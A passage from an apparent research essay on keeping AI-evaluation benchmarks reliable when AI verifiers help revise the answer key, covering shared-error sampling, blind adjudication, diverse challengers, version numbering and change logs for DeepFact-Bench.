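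$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - f}{s - f}$$

In the example this gives 0.14 / 0.7, or 20%. The adjustment is probably too small, because the verifier and the key both missed the shared errors, which suggests that these errors are harder to spot than planted ones. The experts also shouldn't know which claims are agreements, or they may not search as hard.

Shared errors can be rare or very common. In *SynthAVE*, experts settled the 11.1% of cases where the majority of AI judges disagreed with the original label. An expert then checked 400 of the agreed cases and overturned 12. All 12 came from cases where the judges had been split, and none from the 100 where they had been unanimous. A second expert, who could see neither the panel's vote nor the first expert's labels, gave the same label in 395 of the 400 cases. With split and unanimous cases weighted by how common they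 are, the error rate among agreements was 2.37%. The overall error rate of the original labels was therefore

$$0.889 \times 2.37\% + 0.111 \times 66.8\% \approx 9.5\%$$

where 66.8% is the error rate among the disputed labels. If the team had assumed that every agreement was correct, it would have put the accuracy of the original labels at 92.6% instead of 90.5%. The experts overturned "unknown" more often than any other label, in 5% of cases. DeepFact's closest equivalent is Inconclusive, so a maintainer with a small budget might sample those verdicts more heavily.

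In *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings*, Jain, Fütterer and colleagues (2026) found a much higher error rate. They compared human transcripts with their software, which marks when a teacher or a student is speaking. An annotator labelled 5,000 audio clips without seeing the labels from either source, including some clips on which the two agreed. The two were usually right when both had marked the teacher, but when both had marked a student, 56.5% of the audited audio contained the teacher's voice or no speech at all. An audit limited to disagreements would have missed these errors. A likely reason for them is that the transcripts record when each speaker starts but not when they stop, so pauses and interjections count as part of the previous speaker's turn.

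A small sample can also miss errors. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines a cybersecurity benchmark with the help of AI auditors. Reviewers blindly rechecked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the auditors had agreed, and found two wrong labels. Both were among the 25 tasks they checked from a group of 149. Weighting by group size gives an error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 tasks, but the paper warns that this is not an upper bound. The reviewers found no errors in the other 65 tasks they checked. Even if those had been a simple random sample of the remaining 1,251 tasks, up to about 4.5% of the 1,251, or 56 tasks, could still have wrong labels.

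Sampling agreements would be affordable for DeepFact-Bench. At the opening round's pace, checking 100 agreed claims would take about 42 expert-hours and cost roughly $1,300. DeepFact-Eval's GPT-5 version agreed with the key on at least 439 claims. If the experts checked 100 of these and found five shared errors, the margin of error on the version's corrected score would be about 2.7 points. That is precise enough to test a 14-point lead, but not the 1.9-point gap between the GPT-4.1 and Gemini versions.

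Comparing the two verifiers directly works better for a gap that small. Claims that get the same verdict from both add equally to both true scores, so only the claims they disagree on can separate them. If the GPT-4.1 and Gemini versions differ on 90 claims, experts could check all 90 in about 38 hours without looking at the key. In the FDA's example, the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements, so it was right about seven more patients than the established test. This method measures the gap between two verifiers but doesn't show how accurate either one is.

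### Scoring a verifier on a key it did not shape

The FDA also recommends that researchers build a reference standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any samples. Audit-then-score does the opposite, because the verifier's verdicts determine which parts of the key the auditor reviews.

The most direct remedy is to adapt the leave-one-out test from search evaluation by removing a verifier's accepted challenges and re-scoring that verifier. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty data in image collections, ran a similar test on three experts who had labelled the same 400 samples. It rebuilt the labels three times, leaving out one expert each time, and re-scored every error detector using its stored outputs. This takes little computation because no detector has to run again.

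But removing a challenger restores the old verdict, which is often wrong. Removing one of the three experts still left two opinions, because each expert had labelled every sample. Without SmolAgents' 36 accepted challenges on the hidden claims, the key returns to the students' first verdicts, and SmolAgents scores 55.9%, 16.8 points below its true accuracy. That error is twice as large as the one the test was meant to fix, because the test removes 32 correct revisions along with four wrong ones.

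The test is still useful as a warning. If a verifier's rank barely changes without its own challenges, they had little effect on its rank. If the rank drops sharply, the maintainers know which revisions to recheck, though not whether those revisions were wrong.

The maintainers have to remove related challengers together. If they removed only the challenges of DeepFact-Eval's GPT-5 version, the revisions won by its GPT-4.1 version would remain. Removing both versions returns the key to its state after round 1, when it was wrong on 28 hidden claims instead of 13. As a compromise, the maintainers could keep a revision if a challenger of a different design gave the same verdict. The published algorithm allows this because it stores all of a challenger's verdicts, not just the disputed ones. But this would also keep any mistake that the two designs share.

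Another option is to have a verifier challenge a random half of the claims and score it on the other half, which different verifiers had challenged. The scoring half would keep its corrections, but none would come from the verifier being scored. The score would be less precise. For a verifier that scores 85%, the margin of error would grow from 2.8 points on 621 claims to 4.0 on half as many. Having several challengers examine each claim would also take more rounds. If the challengers had similar habits, this method would remove very little of the bias.

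Buchanan and colleagues separated roles differently when they repaired Terminal-Bench. They found defects partly from agents' earlier attempts but measured the effect of the repairs with a separate set of runs, so an agent's lucky success in the earlier attempts couldn't raise its score in the new runs. But any repairs that suited an agent's usual way of working would still help it there. They also required human maintainers to approve every repair, which addresses errors by an AI auditor acting alone but requires more human work.

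### Hiding which verdict is already in the key

In DeepFact's study, the students ruled on challenges to their own verdicts, with the agent's verdict and rationale shown alongside. They made mistakes both by being too attached to their own answers and by being too impressed by the agent's.

In blind adjudication, the adjudicator doesn't see which verdict is already in the answer key or who wrote each rationale. Huang and colleagues used it when they examined 17 of DeepFact-Eval's disagreements with SciFact, but not in the audits that built their own benchmark. It would be harder to use there because the students would recognise their own writing. A second expert from the same narrow field would have to rule instead, and such experts are scarce. In the team's pilot, experts from neighbouring specialties deferred to the first verdict. Hiding that verdict should prevent this, but those experts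 would still lack the necessary knowledge.

Even a new expert could probably guess the source from a rationale's length and style. The maintainers could require both sides to use the same form, with a verdict, up to three quoted passages and a short explanation of how each bears on the claim. Limiting length would also reduce the advantage of padding, but it could hurt a correct case that needs many sources. If a language model rewrote both rationales in a common style, the maintainers would have to check that it kept the decisive details.

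Blind review also needs a rule for cases that nobody can settle, such as seven of the 17 in the SciFact review. If the old verdict stands, the answer key changes more slowly, but its existing errors are more likely to remain. If the maintainers leave those claims out of the score, the benchmark loses some of its hardest claims. Under either rule, a persuasive argument for a wrong verdict can still sway reviewers, because hiding its source doesn't make it less convincing.

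### Choosing challengers and auditors with different habits

Using different models for different roles should reduce the errors that challengers and auditors share. *SynthAVE* found that three judges from three model families, each with one prompt, were 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for three judges from one family with different prompts. This suggests that changing the prompts helps less than changing the models.

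But changing the model also has limits. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the questions were shuffled to break any link between their answers. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the key. Some of those keys are probably wrong, but the models' votes alone can't show which. The paper presents the questions as candidates for review. If a maintainer automatically changed the key whenever the models agreed, their shared errors would be marked as correct.

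Several models can still find more candidates than one, as they did when Tu and colleagues audited 50 biology tasks. The five models' audits cost $14.38 in total and took less than 12 minutes. But they produced 383 findings, including duplicates, or more than seven per task. Sorting through those findings takes far more expert time than running the models.

For DeepFact-Bench, using different search tools may matter as much as using different models. A challenger that searches beyond Google could correct wrong verdicts caused by failed searches, as in the Vale Novo example, but not those caused by misreading a source.

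The current entry rule works against such variety because it does not account for how verifiers differ from earlier challengers. GPT-Researcher, for example, was never audited. Its published scores imply that it would dispute about 190 verdicts on the test split, nearly always by calling a sentence Supported that the key rejects. Most of these challenges would be wrong, and many would concern planted errors. But they would also make experts look again at true sentences that earlier challengers had rejected after a failed search. At the faster pace of the later rounds, reviewing all 190 would take about 24 hours. The maintainers could first review a random 50 and continue only if several were correct.

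Letting in weak challengers risks adding errors to the key. If auditors gave up correct verdicts at the first-round rate of 17%, 150 wrong challenges would add about 26 errors. Experts would therefore need to treat such a challenger's objections as leads and do their own search before changing the key.

### Numbered versions and re-scored outputs

All these procedures still change the key, so researchers need to know which key produced a score. Suppose verifier M scores 82.0% on version 1 of a 1,000-claim benchmark. The maintainers then revise 60 verdicts to make version 2, and verifier N scores 84.0% on it. N seems to be two points ahead.

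Of the 60 revised claims, M gave the old verdict on 15 and the new one on 45, while N gave the old verdict on 10 and the new one on 50. Re-scoring both verifiers on both versions gives a different result.

| Verifier | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| M | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| N | 80.0% | 84.0% |

M scores higher than N on either version of the key. N seemed better only because it was scored against the newer key, which both verifiers match more often.

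Huang and colleagues recommend comparing scores only on one stated version, which prevents such mistakes. Buchanan and colleagues want each release of a benchmark to have a version number, a public record of changes and a digest for every task. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it reveals any later edit, even one missing from the record.

Epstein (2026) corrected an outdated answer in the key to *AusClinBench*, which asks AI models about Australian clinical rules. The question asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The key required ten years or until age 21, based on a 2017 review, but since 2020 the national guideline had recommended at least five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. Of the 28 models tested, 19 had given the current answer and lost the point, while eight had given the outdated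 answer and received it. Epstein re-scored the stored answers without running any model again, which moved each score up or down by 0.7 points.

Stored outputs were not enough to re-score the whole benchmark, however. In a second test, the models had received the text of the relevant rule along with each question, and for this question the text was outdated. Epstein marked those 28 results as unmeasured, since nobody knows what the models would have answered with the right text. Terminal-Bench has the same limitation, because an agent's old attempt doesn't show what it would have done in a repaired environment. DeepFact-Bench is easier to re-score because changing a verdict doesn't change the claim or its report, so the old outputs can usually still be used.

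The version number should also reflect how a change affects scores. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025), which covers a benchmark for text-embedding models, adapts a numbering system from software. A major version breaks compatibility with earlier code, a minor version adds tasks without affecting existing results, and a patch fixes bugs or documentation. Epstein numbered the rheumatic fever correction 1.4.1, as if it were a patch, but correcting that one answer changed all 28 scores. For a benchmark with a revisable key, it would be safer to treat any change of verdict, however small, as a new scoring version.

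A version has to cover the scoring rules and the AI judges as well as the answers. *AusClinBench* at first excluded questions that no model had answered correctly. When Epstein added 15 models, some of those questions came back into the score. This change and repairs to two questions moved the older models' scores by up to about 1.4 points. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar and translation benchmark, uses a single panel of AI judges for each leaderboard version and keeps old scores under the version that produced them. *ROSE* (2026), which uses an AI judge to evaluate database queries, labels each score with the judge's model and release month. A new judge replaces the old one only if it does better on all four measures of agreement with a validation set. DeepFact's maintainers could apply the same rule to agent auditors, because a new auditor may read "as stated" more strictly under the same instructions.

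### What a change log can show

A useful change log for DeepFact-Bench would record the old and new verdicts, both rationales, the challenger, the auditor, and the models and search tools they used. It would also say whether each revision was due to an old mistake, new evidence or a change of standard. Outsiders could then count the revisions each challenger had won, re-score the challenger without those revisions, and see whether one type of verifier caused most of the changes. Keeping the log would take very little work compared with the audits.

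The log would make some drift visible but would not prevent it. An auditor can accept a wrong challenge and still document it perfectly, and a shared error never appears in the log. If an auditor's standard shifts gradually, each ruling may look reasonable on its own, so someone would have to compare early and late rulings on similar claims to notice the shift.

Re-scoring old outputs can also be unfair when the evidence has changed. Suppose a verifier correctly marks a claim Supported in 2026, and a new study refutes the claim in 2027. The verifier then loses a point under the 2028 key, even though the study didn't exist when it marked the claim. If the log separates new evidence from corrected mistakes, researchers can leave such claims out of the comparison. Otherwise they have to run the old verifier again, which may be impossible if its underlying model is no longer available.

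Replacing the benchmark may eventually be better than continuing to revise it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that developers plan a benchmark's retirement when they create it. DeepFact's published policy covers when the maintainers may stop revising the key, but not when others should stop using it. The maintainers could use the change log to decide this, for example by retiring the benchmark once a set share of its verdicts came from a single challenger design and had not been confirmed by an independent expert.
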